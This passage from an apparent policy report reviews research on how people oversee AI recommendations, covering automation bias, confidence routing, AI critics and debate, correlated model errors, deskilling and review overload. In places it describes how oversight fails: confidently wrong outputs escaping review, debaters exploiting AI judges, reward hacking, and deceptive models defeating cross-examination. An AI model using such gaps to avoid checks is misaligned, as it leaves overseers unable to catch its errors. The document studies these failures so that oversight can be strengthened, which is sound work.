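Several researchers recommend that people record their own judgment before they see an AI's. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reported in 2021 that techniques of this kind, which force people to think before accepting advice, can reduce over-reliance. But in the heart-sound trial, the order made no difference overall, and in the last block the participants who judged first were right about 52% of the sounds, while those who saw the AI's advice first were right about 65%. In *From Tool to Teammate*, clinicians who gave their opinion first also did no better than those who saw the AI's first.

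An overseer who judges a case before seeing the AI's answer has her own answer to compare with it, but judging first gives her no reason to prefer hers if she believes the system is right 96% of the time. It might help more if she had to write down her reasons, or if she knew how often she and the system had been right on similar cases, but the heart-sound trial tested neither measure.

In each of the last three blocks, the first answers were more accurate on average than the final ones, so an agency that asks its overseers to judge first should keep those judgments and act on them. It could send a file for review whenever an overseer's first judgment conflicts with the system's recommendation, even if she later changes her mind. This would lead to more reviews, many of them needless, but it wouldn't depend on her being confident enough to maintain her objection.

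### Rejecting correct advice

People also reject AI advice that is correct. In *A randomized crossover study of cardiologist reporting of severe aortic stenosis*, five cardiologists read 200 heart ultrasound scans, half of which showed a severe narrowing of the aortic valve. Without AI, they misdiagnosed about a fifth of the severe cases. They then read the scans with an AI that had flagged every severe case, and their error rate fell only slightly. Most of the errors involved a type of severe narrowing in which the pressure readings look less alarming, and the cardiologists kept making them even when the AI prompted the correct diagnosis. They had some reason for caution, because the AI also flagged some moderate cases.

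The same people can reject an AI's correct advice and accept its wrong advice in one session. In the first block of the heart-sound trial, the AI classified 90% of the sounds correctly, but the participants classified only 81% correctly. They must have rejected at least a tenth of its correct advice, and perhaps as much as a fifth. A few minutes later, they accepted much of its wrong advice. In the mammography experiment, even the very experienced radiologists chose the wrong rating for 18% of the images on which the suggestion was correct.

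Simply telling overseers to trust an AI more, or less, therefore risks exchanging one kind of mistake for the other. They need help telling good advice from bad. People can already do this to some extent: the heart-sound participants did better than the failing AI in each of the last three blocks. But *Should artificial intelligence be used in conjunction with Neuroimaging* cites a study in which physicians were more likely to accept a correct suggested diagnosis than to reject a wrong one. An overseer with that tendency will do more to improve an agency's average results than to help it catch the system's errors.

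### From the laboratory to the office

In nearly all these experiments, the AI made errors far more often than a system worth using would. It was wrong about 30% of the later mammograms and half of the cars. If the agency's system errs in 1% of cases, an overseer who reads 20 files a day will see about one error a week. After a long run of good advice, she may no longer be looking for mistakes, so the experiments may underestimate how often she would miss an error.

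Other features of the experiments could make people seem worse at noticing errors than they are at work. Participants in the heart-sound study could not examine the patient, and Vicente and Matute's participants were students and members of the public. The teachers earned 50 cents for charity by completing a survey that typically took about seven minutes. Nobody's health or income depended on the answers. At work, an official can phone an applicant, ask a colleague or put a difficult file aside until the morning, and she may know from experience which kinds of report the system misreads.

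The errors are also artificial. The teachers had a list of the correct answers, which makes their failure to fix the grade more worrying, because real errors rarely come with an answer key. But a real system may make errors on the same cases that people find hard. To tell whether people missed an error because they deferred to the AI or because the case was hard, researchers need to know how people do on the same cases without advice. The heart-sound trial and Vicente and Matute's third experiment included this comparison, but many studies do not.

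Finally, most participants were using an AI to help them get a diagnosis or a price right. Few had the separate job of finding the AI's errors, and Schlicker and colleagues say researchers still need to test training for a clearly defined oversight role. The agency's planted errors would come closer to such a test than any of these experiments, because its overseers would encounter them during their regular work, at their usual pace and among hundreds of correct recommendations.

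## Whether AI can help people check AI

In most of those experiments, the AI gave people an answer to accept or reject. A developer could instead build an assistant that helps an overseer find another system's mistakes. Researchers call this amplified oversight, which means using AI to help people supervise AI systems that may be more capable than they are. Many call it scalable oversight, but Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind point out that this name can also mean checking a very large number of outputs.

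The problem is most pressing for the companies that develop AI, because they train models partly on people's ratings of the outputs. If raters cannot tell a correct answer from one that only looks correct, training will reward answers that look correct. A benefits agency has the same problem on a smaller scale whenever its overseers approve a plausible but mistaken refusal.

In critique, one form of amplified oversight, an AI points out possible flaws in an output and a person decides whether they are real. In debate, which Geoffrey Irving and others proposed in 2018, two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a judge. Its proponents hope that refuting a lie is easier than telling one convincingly. In routing, software accepts the AI's answer when the AI's confidence is high and sends the remaining cases to people. An organisation can combine these methods, for example by giving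 people an assistant for the cases it routes to them.

### Routing by confidence

Jain and colleagues tested routing on 1,918 sentences from answers that Google's chatbot gave to users in late 2023 and early 2024. Trained raters had already established which sentences were accurate. The AI fact-checker, a version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, split each sentence into claims, searched the web, picked out quotations, reasoned about each claim and gave a verdict. It did this 50 times per sentence. The most common verdict became its final one, and its confidence was the share of usable attempts that gave that verdict.

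The AI was right about 87.7% of the sentences, while people recruited online averaged 75.1%. The researchers then kept the AI's verdict when its confidence was above 62% and used people's majority verdict for the other 280 sentences. On those 280, people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. When people also saw the AI's search results and the quotations it had selected, overall accuracy reached 91.3%.

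Some of that last improvement may have come from practice, because the final experiment was open to people who had taken part in earlier ones. The researchers also chose the confidence threshold on the same sentences they used to measure accuracy, which can make a threshold look slightly better than it is.

Routing has a weakness that the overall figures do not show. The AI made about 236 errors, but the 280 sentences that people checked contained only about 111 of them. The AI was confident about the other 125 or so, and nobody checked those. An agency that sent its overseers only the doubtful files would give them no chance to catch the system's confident mistakes.

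### What an assistant should show

Jain and colleagues also ran ten experiments on the sentences the AI was least confident about. One group of people worked alone, and the other nine groups saw different parts of the AI's output. The table gives eight of the ten results for the 280 sentences. "Better" and "worse" mean a statistically significant difference from working alone.

| What people saw | Accuracy when the AI was right | Accuracy when the AI was wrong | Overall |
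|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results | No clear change | No clear change | 68.7% |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% (better) | 64.0% (no clear change) | 73.3% |
| Verdict | Better | No clear change | No clear change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse | No clear change |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% (better) | About 45% (worse) | 69.8% |
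| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% (better) | Worse | No clear change |
| Two such outputs with opposite verdicts | No clear change | No clear change | 64.9% |

The 45% is estimated from the other figures. The remaining two groups saw the AI's reasoning without its verdict. They did better when the AI was right and not clearly worse when it was wrong, but their overall improvement could have been due to chance.

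The fullest explanations helped people most when the AI was right and hurt them most when it was wrong, so these effects largely cancelled out. Showing people quoted evidence without a verdict was the only approach that raised overall accuracy significantly. A quotation can be useful even if the AI has drawn the wrong conclusion from it, and people who see no verdict have to reach their own. People shown only the evidence also spent much longer on each sentence than people working alone. The software checked that every quotation appeared word for word in the search results, so the AI could choose a misleading quotation but could not invent one.

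Neither warnings nor money stopped people from relying too much on the AI. Every version of the assistant carried a warning that it might mislead. In a further test, the researchers offered people a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they scored at least 80%. Among people working alone, the bonus seemed to raise accuracy on the sentences that the AI got wrong from 61% to 67%. People who saw the AI's reasoning and verdict still relied on them too much.

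### When people outgrow the assistant

In a later round of experiments, the same pool of people checked facts more accurately on their own, averaging 82.7% on the full set of sentences, up from 75.1% in the first round. On the 280 harder sentences, they averaged 74.1% alone. Quoted evidence no longer detectably helped them, and seeing the AI's full output, including its confidence, lowered their accuracy on the harder sentences to 70.0%.

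As people become more practised at checking, they gain less from the AI's research but can still be misled by its mistaken conclusions. Jain and colleagues therefore call complementarity, in which people and AI together outperform either alone, "a moving target". An agency that tested an assistant on new recruits could find a year later that it was making the same people less accurate. The agency would need to repeat the test as its staff gained experience, as well as when it changed models. A better model might find evidence that even practised checkers overlook, but it might also leave fewer cases where people judge better than the AI.

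### Questioning the model

An overseer could also try to expose an AI's mistakes by questioning it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in *Confirmation bias*, asked 192 people four questions each, on contract law, the law of evidence, medicine and Lojban, an invented language. People chose between two possible answers to each question, questioned the language model GPT-3.5, and then answered again. The researchers had given them advice on cross-examining the model, such as clearing the conversation and asking the same thing in a different way. When the researchers had asked the model the questions directly, it had answered three of each person's four correctly.

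People's accuracy rose from 55% to 71%, still below the model's 75%. Each person faced one question that the model had got wrong, and 72 of the 192 people (37.5%) ended up with the right answer to it. In terms of the formula for the value of a check, they passed 62.5% of the model's errors and overturned about 18% of its correct answers.

In 20 of those 72 cases, the model gave the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, people caught it contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from what it told them. Catching contradictions works against a confused model, but this would probably fail against one that was consistently wrong or trained to deceive.

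Before asking questions, half of the participants had also read a model-written argument for each answer. They were right more often than the others when the model was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, a difference that could be chance. Recchia and colleagues had not planned the analysis of the model's wrong answers, so that result needs repeating, but it suggests that opposing arguments could be useful to an agency that cares more about missed errors than about average accuracy.

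### Looking things up afterwards

Participants in the first study could not consult outside sources, so Recchia and colleagues ran a second study that allowed it. They hired 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions each. For every question, people read an answer and explanation from GPT-4, knowing that its answers were right most of the time, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4 was right 75% of the time, and people's final answers were right 74% of the time. A second group also received a list of points to research, written by GPT-4, and their final answers were right 73% of the time. Experts thought only about 40% of those points were likely to lead a non-specialist in a useful direction.

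People became more confident in GPT-4's answers after researching them, even when the answers were wrong. This effect persisted among people who could earn $15 for each correct answer. Recchia and colleagues attribute it to confirmation bias, the tendency to look for and favour support for what one already believes. A wrong answer can contain many correct statements, and confirming them can make the conclusion seem sounder. Similarly, an overseer might confirm that five sentences in a refusal are true and become more confident in a conclusion that does not follow from them.

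Ten more people did the research without seeing any AI answers, and they also averaged 73%. Two of them scored about 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 people who had seen GPT-4's answers, while two others scored 50% and 58%. The researchers did not assign people to this group at random, and ten people are too few for a firm conclusion. Still, the wide spread suggests that seeing an AI's answer may move people's accuracy closer to the AI's, which would help weak checkers and hold back strong ones. An agency that looked only at averages would not notice that its best overseers had got worse.

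### An earlier success reconsidered

A well-known earlier experiment was more encouraging. In *Measuring progress on scalable oversight for large language models* (2022), the AI researcher Samuel Bowman and others found that people who could talk to a model did better than both the model and people working alone, on general knowledge questions and on reading comprehension.

Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the conversations and found that, on the knowledge questions, people sent an average of 4.5 messages when they ended with a correct answer and 5.6 when they ended with a wrong one. In a repeat of the experiment, the averages were 3.6 and 5.8. One explanation is that people answered from their own knowledge when they could and otherwise accepted the model's answer. That strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone, as long as people can answer some questions that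 the model gets wrong, but it requires no skill at finding the model's mistakes.

The reanalysis does not prove this explanation, because hard questions could lead to both longer conversations and more wrong answers. The pattern was also absent from the reading task, where people using the model had also outperformed the model alone.

If the explanation is right, the advantage will shrink as models' knowledge grows. The models in these studies were already old when the results came out. Recchia and colleagues used versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 from 2023, and current models have far more knowledge and probably produce fewer contradictions. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to how an overseer would do with a model from late 2026. But confirmation bias is a human tendency, and more fluent and knowledgeable answers could make it harder to resist.

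### Debate in front of human judges

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments with 507 people that used a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5. Two copies of the model argued for opposite answers in three short rounds. The questions were about little-known developments in science and technology, such as whether American policy in the 1970s had restricted an existing market for supersonic flight. About half of the judges started with a false belief about the general topic.

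Reading a debate raised the judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%. Other judges heard from a single AI adviser that had to argue for one answer, right or wrong, and their accuracy fell from 51.3% to 48.8%. Each question had two possible answers and there were only about a hundred judges in each condition, so 57.6% is not clearly better than guessing. The debate group also started ten points lower, which left it more room to improve.

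*AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), an earlier study, found a similar advantage for debate on a more familiar subject, claims about COVID-19. Among people who started with mainstream views, debate raised accuracy from 64.2% to 71.1%, while a single adviser lowered it from 63.4% to 55.9%. People with sceptical views improved under both methods, and the difference between the methods could have been due to chance.

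An adviser that has to defend a wrong answer half the time is a weak baseline for testing debate. A real assistant normally defends the answer it rates as most likely, and is often right. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test in which human judges did better with an oversight method than with a modern model that picked its own answer. The opposing arguments they tested produced no clear overall gain over such a model. Opposing outputs did not help in Jain and colleagues' experiments either, although the assistant had no training in debate and people had to read twice as much text as in any other condition.

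Debate seems to help most when the debaters have information that the judge lacks. Carro and colleagues cite experiments in which debate worked when only the debaters could read the text under discussion, but worked less consistently when they had no such advantage. An overseer with an hour to review a 300-page file is in much the same position as a judge who can't read the text, because each debater could direct her to pages she would not have reached. If she has already read the file carefully, a debate may add little.

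Carro and colleagues also combined judges' separate answers by majority vote, and accuracy rose from 43.1% before the debate to 62.5% after it. Giving more weight to confident judges raised accuracy after the debate to 65.3%. Other groups discussed the question after reading the debate, and their accuracy hardly changed, from 63.0% to 62.2%. An agency's panel might therefore be just as accurate if it voted without a discussion.

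The study gives less reason to replace human judges with AI ones. In panels of seven copies of one model, judges in the minority gave up a correct answer during discussion 16.5% of the time, but gave up a wrong one 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, they gave up a correct answer 11.1% of the time and a wrong one 27.8% of the time. The researchers had instructed the models to hold particular beliefs and had also given the mixed panels varied personas, so the improvement may not come entirely from using different models.

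Developers can also use debate earlier, when training a model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026) concerns training on feedback from an AI, where models can learn to earn high scores without doing what the developer wanted. If models did this less, overseers would have fewer errors to catch. However, Carro and colleagues cite another study in which debaters learned to exploit the weaknesses of the AI judging them.

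### What an AI critic misses

An AI critic can only point out flaws it finds. *Tampered ML* (2026) tested leading models by having them compare pairs of research proposals that differed by one planted flaw. The models missed many of the flaws, and their choices depended partly on which proposal came first. They also favoured detailed, conventional-looking proposals even when those features contained the flaw. An overseer could easily assume that work is sound because a critic reported no flaws, and so make an error of omission.

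Critics can also raise too many objections. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, had five models check restaurant recommendations, some of which broke one of the customer's requirements. The models could always see a review that revealed the problem, and they caught more than 99% of the errors. The researchers also varied how much detail each recommendation gave about the checks behind it. As the detail increased, the share of correct recommendations that the most susceptible model rejected rose from 58% to 96%. The rates for the two most advanced models barely changed. An overseer who received that many false alarms would soon learn to ignore the model's objections, including the few valid ones.

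A person may add nothing to the work of a good AI critic. Jain and colleagues cite CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in computer code. It outperformed individual people, but people working with it did not outperform the model alone.

Reading the same critique may also make panel members' assessments more alike. *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026) reports a small trial in which four people rated a scientific paper after reading the same AI critique. They gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6, while the original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. A trial with four people and one paper is too small to establish an effect, but an agency could check whether its own panel's assessments narrow in the same way.

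Some tools help people search for errors but leave the judging to them. *ExCritique* (2026) describes a visual display for examining AI-written explanations alongside their automatic quality scores. In a controlled study, participants found more problematic examples with this display than with a simpler tool.

### How alike models' errors are

All these methods work better if the assistant does not share the system's mistakes. Raw agreement is a poor guide to this, because two accurate models agree most of the time even if they have nothing in common. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* starts from a standard measure that corrects for this:

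similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

Here two models agree on a question if both are right or both are wrong. Suppose each model answers 90% of a set of yes-or-no questions correctly. If their errors were independent, both would be right on 81% of the questions and both wrong on 1%, so they would agree on 82%. If they actually agree on 91%, their similarity is (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5. A value of 0 means they agree no more than independent models would, and 1 means they agree on every question. For questions with more than two options, the paper refines the measure to account for which wrong answers the models favour and how strongly.

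On this measure, more capable models made more similar mistakes across a set of 130 models, even when the models came from different developers. Models acting as judges also favoured models that resembled them, as in the grading tests by Kim and colleagues, even after accounting for real differences in accuracy. One judge from the Qwen family marked a smaller Qwen model right 71% of the time and a Llama model right 67% of the time, although the smaller Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%.

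Spiro found that the forecasting errors of three models from different companies (OpenAI, Anthropic and Google) had an average correlation of 0.77 on 568 questions. Human forecasters' errors usually have correlations between 0.1 and 0.3. If n forecasters are equally accurate and their errors have correlation r, averaging their forecasts reduces error as much as averaging n / (1 + (n − 1)r) independent ones. By that formula, the three models are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, while three people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to about 2.1. The comparison is rough because the human figures come from other research with different questions. An unexpected event would also make all the forecasts wrong together, whether or not the forecasters thought alike.

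Models in the same family tend to make more similar errors. Kim and colleagues found that two Llama models, one built on the other, gave the same wrong answer 97% of the time when both were wrong. Across 349 models, sharing a developer was associated with about 7 percentage points more agreement on wrong answers, and sharing a basic architecture with about 8 points more.

### An assistant from the same family

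Suppose the agency's system is wrong in 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no cases, and an overseer's assistant has the same error rate. If their errors were independent, the assistant would repeat about 10 of the system's 100 errors and contradict the other 90. With a similarity of 0.5 it would repeat 55, and with a similarity of 0.9 it would repeat 91. In that last case, an overseer who noticed only the errors her assistant contradicted would catch at most nine of the 100, even though the assistant was right in 90% of all cases.

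An assistant that runs on the same model as the system it is checking can still catch some errors. When people questioned GPT-3.5, it sometimes gave the right answer to a question it had earlier got wrong. Asking again can correct mistakes that depend on chance or on the wording of a request, but it won't help much if the model consistently misreads a certain kind of medical report.

The fact-checking experiments by Jain and colleagues are a partial exception to the warning about shared model families. Their assistant and the chatbot it checked both came from Google's Gemini family, yet the assistant's evidence helped people. It collected quotations from websites, which could contradict both models. The researchers did not test an assistant from another company, so nobody knows whether one would have helped more. The agency's equivalent of those websites is the applicant's original documents.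 An assistant that quotes the surgeon's letter, rather than the system's summary of it, gives the overseer something she can check and avoids passing on any mistake in the summary.

### Designs that leave an independent check

An assistant that quotes original documents without giving a verdict leaves the conclusion to the overseer, but it still chooses what she reads. If the assistant and the system both miss the same letter, she may never see it. She therefore needs the whole file and enough time to search some files herself. The agency could test this by planting errors that she can find only by reading pages the assistant didn't quote.

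Routing uses the AI's confidence to select which cases people see, so overseers should also get a random sample of the rest. They should not know which cases came from that sample, because they might read those less carefully.

In a debate, one side always argues against a refusal, whereas a critic that finds nothing wrong raises no objection. This could help an overseer who is inclined to agree with the system. But two copies of one model may both miss the page that matters, and one side will always be arguing for a wrong answer. The overseer has to check their quotations against the file, or she could reward the better writer.

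Overseers judge least independently when an assistant gives them a verdict with a persuasive explanation, even if the assistant comes from another company. An agency that wants such an assistant for its speed should at least act on the judgments that overseers record before they open it. An overseer could then read quotations from the original documents and record a second judgment before she sees a verdict. None of these experiments tested that whole sequence, and it would take up much of the time the assistant was supposed to save.

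## Whether unassisted overseers can stay competent and free to refuse

Many of the safeguards proposed for the agency's panel need people who can judge a file without AI. The two members who decline assistance do this every day, their colleagues must do it before they open the assistant, and whoever reviews an objection should not depend on the same model. These people must keep their skills while software does most of the work around them, and they need enough time to read and an employer who accepts their way of working.

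### Unaided detection after routine AI use

The best-known evidence of lost skill comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor (an endoscopist) examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that in late 2021 began using an AI to mark suspected growths. The software ran only on some days, and the researchers compared colonoscopies from the three months before it was introduced with those from AI-free days in the three months after. Each of the 19 endoscopists had already done more than 2,000 procedures.

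Before they started using AI, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, when working without it, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. The true fall could plausibly be as small as 1.6 percentage points or as large as 10.5.

The study cannot show that AI caused the fall. Poland suspended its national screening programme in January 2022, which let the centres take more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of procedures in the study nearly doubled. The fall may have happened because the endoscopists were busier, and the researchers had no record of how long they spent inspecting each bowel. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* adds that neither the number of adenomas per procedure nor the detection of advanced ones fell significantly, which is hard to reconcile with a real loss of skill. Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss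 of skills* (2025) quotes Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, as also warning against blaming AI alone.

A later Norwegian trial found no such loss. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 endoscopists through 5,013 colonoscopies, first without AI, then with it, then without it again. The Norwegian rates in the table count patients with at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more, so they are not directly comparable with the Polish ones.

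| Endoscopists | Before AI | With AI | Without AI afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poland, experienced | 28.4% | 25.3% | 22.4% |
| Norway, experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Norway, inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

Even with the AI on, the Polish endoscopists found fewer adenomas than they had before they started using it. Either the AI only partly made up for a loss of skill, or something else, such as the busier clinics, lowered detection whether or not the AI was on.

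Timing may explain why the two studies differ. The Polish endoscopists were still using AI on other days, while the Norwegians had stopped, so Pedersen and colleagues suggest that any loss may be temporary. The studies also conflict less than they seem to, because the Norwegian results for experienced endoscopists are compatible with a fall of up to about five percentage points. Of those six endoscopists, three did worse after using AI and three did better.

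A third study, from a single centre, followed endoscopists for three years. The editorial *Long-term learning and not deskilling* reports that their unaided detection did not decline, and that those who were already good at finding adenomas improved. Some of the researchers had helped develop the AI system. The team behind the Polish study called its work hypothesis-generating in a reply to letters, and that assessment seems right.

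One of those letters questions whether a decline would be a problem. Van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a response under the same title, describe "skill reallocation", in which doctors spend less time practising what a tool does reliably and give more attention to other parts of the job. They think this becomes unsafe only if an institution fails to preserve the skills people need when the tool is absent or misleading. An overseer's whole job, though, is to notice when the tool is misleading, so an agency whose staff forget how to format a letter still needs them to be able to read a medical report.

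### What refusers may keep and what they may lack

Experiments give clearer evidence that using AI can weaken unaided work, at least for a short time. In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) asked people to solve fraction problems and gave a random half an AI assistant that already had the answers. After about ten minutes, the researchers removed it without warning. In the larger of two experiments, with 585 people, those who had used the assistant solved 71% of the last three problems, compared with 77% for those who never had it.

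How people used the assistant seemed to matter more than having it. People who mainly asked it for answers solved 65% of the final problems, compared with 76% for those who asked for hints. The 37 people who had the assistant but reported not using it solved 89%, although they had scored about the same as everyone else on an initial test. They are the closest thing in these studies to people who refuse, but whatever made them choose to work alone, such as determination or pride, may also explain their scores.

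*How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (Wu, Belem and Fu, 2026) reports a similar pattern with logic puzzles. People who asked an AI for help did worse once it was gone, and those who did more of the reasoning themselves improved more. However, *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* (2026) describes one study in which AI help led to no later loss of skill, and another in which unrestricted AI harmed students' later work in mathematics but a tutor designed to guide them largely avoided the harm.

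Fact-checking is the task closest to oversight. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation but Build No Lasting Discernment* (2025) reports that people judged news items 21 percentage points more accurately during sessions with an AI. But by the fourth week, their accuracy on new items immediately after using it had dropped by 15.3 points, mostly because they missed more fakes. Their accuracy before each session did not change significantly, so they may have become less careful for a while without losing any skill. An agency could therefore schedule unaided reading at the start of the day, before anyone uses an AI assistant.

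People who refuse to use AI may not learn what its mistakes look like. Working well with AI also appears to be a separate ability from working well alone, and training with AI may even improve later work without it. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025), in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training*, found that endoscopists who had trained with AI later did better on their own than those who had trained conventionally. But the study had only six endoscopists, so differences in talent could easily explain the result. An agency can teach refusers some of what they miss, without asking them to give up their objection, by letting them study old files that the system misread.

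None of these studies compares people who have refused AI for years with people who have used it for years, or tests either group as overseers of an AI system. The longest studies follow doctors looking for growths, and the randomised ones mostly measure effects over minutes or weeks. We can therefore only guess whether someone who refused AI for five years would be a better overseer than colleagues who used it. She would have more practice at reading files, but they would have seen far more of the assistant's behaviour.

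### Approval fatigue and practice by hand

An overseer who declines an assistant can still be worn down by the system she oversees. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which people who must approve one step after another stop paying attention to what they approve. An unassisted overseer who reads 60 recommendations a day can tire in the same way, perhaps sooner, since she has no summary to help her.

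In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that the more an automated system does, the less practice its operators get at handling its failures. Mitchell and colleagues argue that the same now applies to AI agents, systems that carry out many steps on their own, and write that "oversight degrades the overseer." Tired reviewers could also make the AI worse, because if they approve whatever is fluent and easy to skim, and a developer trains a system on their approvals, the system may learn to produce more output like that.

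The paper's remedies include breaks, regular work without AI, and moving people between assisted and unassisted versions of a task. It also proposes planting errors and watching for warning signs, such as reviews that get shorter while the approval rate stays the same. It acknowledges that this is workplace surveillance and that managers could use the data against staff. The paper bases its case for these measures on earlier research and does not test them together, so it doesn't show how much unaided work would be enough.

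Aviation is the usual model for such practice. The World Economic Forum's *The oversight paradox* argues that people who work with AI need structured practice without it, "just as pilots must regularly fly without autopilot". In fact, the US Federal Aviation Administration requires airline pilots to practise certain manoeuvres by hand in a simulator, but since 2013 it has only encouraged airlines to let them fly by hand when conditions allow.

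Simulator sessions suit flying because an instructor can stage an engine failure and see at once whether the pilot copes. The agency could use its planted errors to test overseers in the same way. But it can't easily reproduce the pilot's motive for staying sharp, because a missed fault endangers the pilot and not the overseer.

### More output than people can read

Even a highly skilled reader can read only so much in a day. Software companies met this limit early because AI now writes much of their code. According to The Decoder, engineers at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, were shipping eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, and one employee had not written any for about five months. In October, Infobae's *Claude wrote more than 90% of Anthropic's code in September* (2026) reported, from a securities filing, that daily code per engineer had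 reached more than 45 times the 2024 level. The two figures may not measure the same thing. But if a colleague's daily code took 20 minutes to read in 2024, 45 times as much would take 15 hours.

Companies have traditionally relied on code review, in which a colleague reads each proposed change before it goes into the product. Newman, Bird and colleagues (2026), in *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices*, surveyed 2,590 developers at a large software company. Since AI began writing code, 56% had found it harder to keep up with reviews and 22% had found it easier. Nearly half said they now settled more often for less thorough reviews than they wanted to do, and 56% felt more drained by the work. One developer described suddenly losing the patience to read line by line.

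Developers who used AI to review the code had no less trouble keeping up than others did, though most of them thought their reviews had become better and faster. Only about 9% of the developers whom the researchers contacted took part, and those with complaints may have been more willing to answer. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) found that open-source maintainers' workload rose after their projects adopted an AI reviewer. In *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), about a quarter of the reviewers surveyed called low-effort AI submissions from newcomers a major problem.

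*Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) examined open-source AI projects from 224 organisations. Between early 2024 and mid-2026, the typical regular contributor's output of code rose by 183%. People still reviewed about 80% of the changes that showed no sign of AI use, but comments per line fell to 46% of their earlier level for those changes and to 36% for changes that showed signs of AI use. Very roughly, reviewers seem to be writing as many comments as before, but on nearly three times as much code. Some of the drop could be harmless if the code has fewer small faults or if software now points them out.

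A manager who counted only how many changes were reviewed would have noticed little. The same could happen at the agency, where every file might still carry two signatures while the signers spend less time reviewing it.

Difficulty is a separate limit, because more time does not help someone who can't follow the material. The World Economic Forum article reports that experts correctly answer about 65% of a set of doctoral-level science questions, while the leading model of 2026 answers about 94%. If their mistakes were unrelated, the model would be right on about eight of every nine questions that only one of them answered correctly. An unaided expert's objections on such questions would therefore mostly be false alarms. Disability files are probably easier for people than these questions, and an applicant's circumstances are not in any textbook, but the agency would have to measure whether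 unaided reviewers do better on them.

Sampling avoids the problem of volume for some purposes. Suppose the agency's system has a recurring fault that affects 1% of files, and an unassisted overseer catches 60% of the errors she sees, as in the earlier example. If she reads 500 randomly chosen files, she has about a 95% chance of catching the fault at least once. At 20 files a day, that takes her five weeks, however many files the system handles. On average, she would catch three real errors and raise about 74 false alarms, and somebody would need time to investigate them.

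Sampling can therefore reveal a pattern of mistakes, but it won't catch a mistake in an applicant's file that falls outside the sample. An agency that can't read every refusal without AI should say so, and not claim to applicants that an independent person has checked each one.

### Who abstains, and who never had the choice

People may work without AI because they object to it, because nobody has offered it to them, or because it costs too much. Only the first is refusal. The difference matters to the agency because someone who lacks access needs a licence and some training, while someone who refuses needs protection from pressure. In the puzzle experiment by Wu and colleagues, people asked for AI help more often when it was made cheaper, so people who rarely use AI may be put off by its price as much as by any objection to it.

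Although access was widespread at the company that Newman and colleagues studied, 18% of respondents had never personally used AI to review code. Some may distrust it, and others may never have got round to trying it. One developer's reason for holding back from full automation was that reading other people's code was the main way to understand what was happening in the product, which would make sense to an overseer.

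Refusing the tool did not keep people away from its output. In the same survey, 93% had seen an AI program comment on changes they were reviewing, and only 1% had no experience of AI review. The agency's two unassisted members could likewise see the assistant's notes if the shared file included them, so they need a version of the file without the notes to keep their independence.

Pressure to use AI can come from a direct order or from a target. Newman and colleagues cite a company whose managers told staff to double their output with AI. The amount of code to review doubled too, and AI largely replaced human reviewers. At the company they surveyed, 41% of respondents felt pressure to review faster at least half the time, and one developer said they had to complete three changes a week. Such targets can make it impractical to read code without AI, even if nobody forbids it.

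Some employers are more explicit. In April 2025 Shopify's chief executive, Tobi Lütke, published a memo telling staff that he expected everyone to use AI effectively and that performance reviews would include questions about it. Later that year Brian Armstrong, who runs the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase, said he had fired engineers who had no good reason for not trying the company's AI tools. The software firm StrongDM goes further and tells its AI agents that "Code must not be reviewed by humans." By contrast, the guidelines of Debian, a volunteer software project, require a person to review every change. That protects human review, but reviewers can still rely on an AI's judgment.

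These cases show that people can lose the freedom to refuse even when no law forbids refusal, but they come from software companies and don't show how common such orders are elsewhere.

### What the law protects

Legal protection is strongest for neurotechnology, a kind of augmentation that hardly any overseer uses. In November 2025, UNESCO's member states adopted a Recommendation on the Ethics of Neurotechnology, which covers devices that read or alter activity in the brain and nerves. It calls for explicit consent and warns against using such devices to monitor employees' productivity, but it binds no employer unless a country writes it into law.

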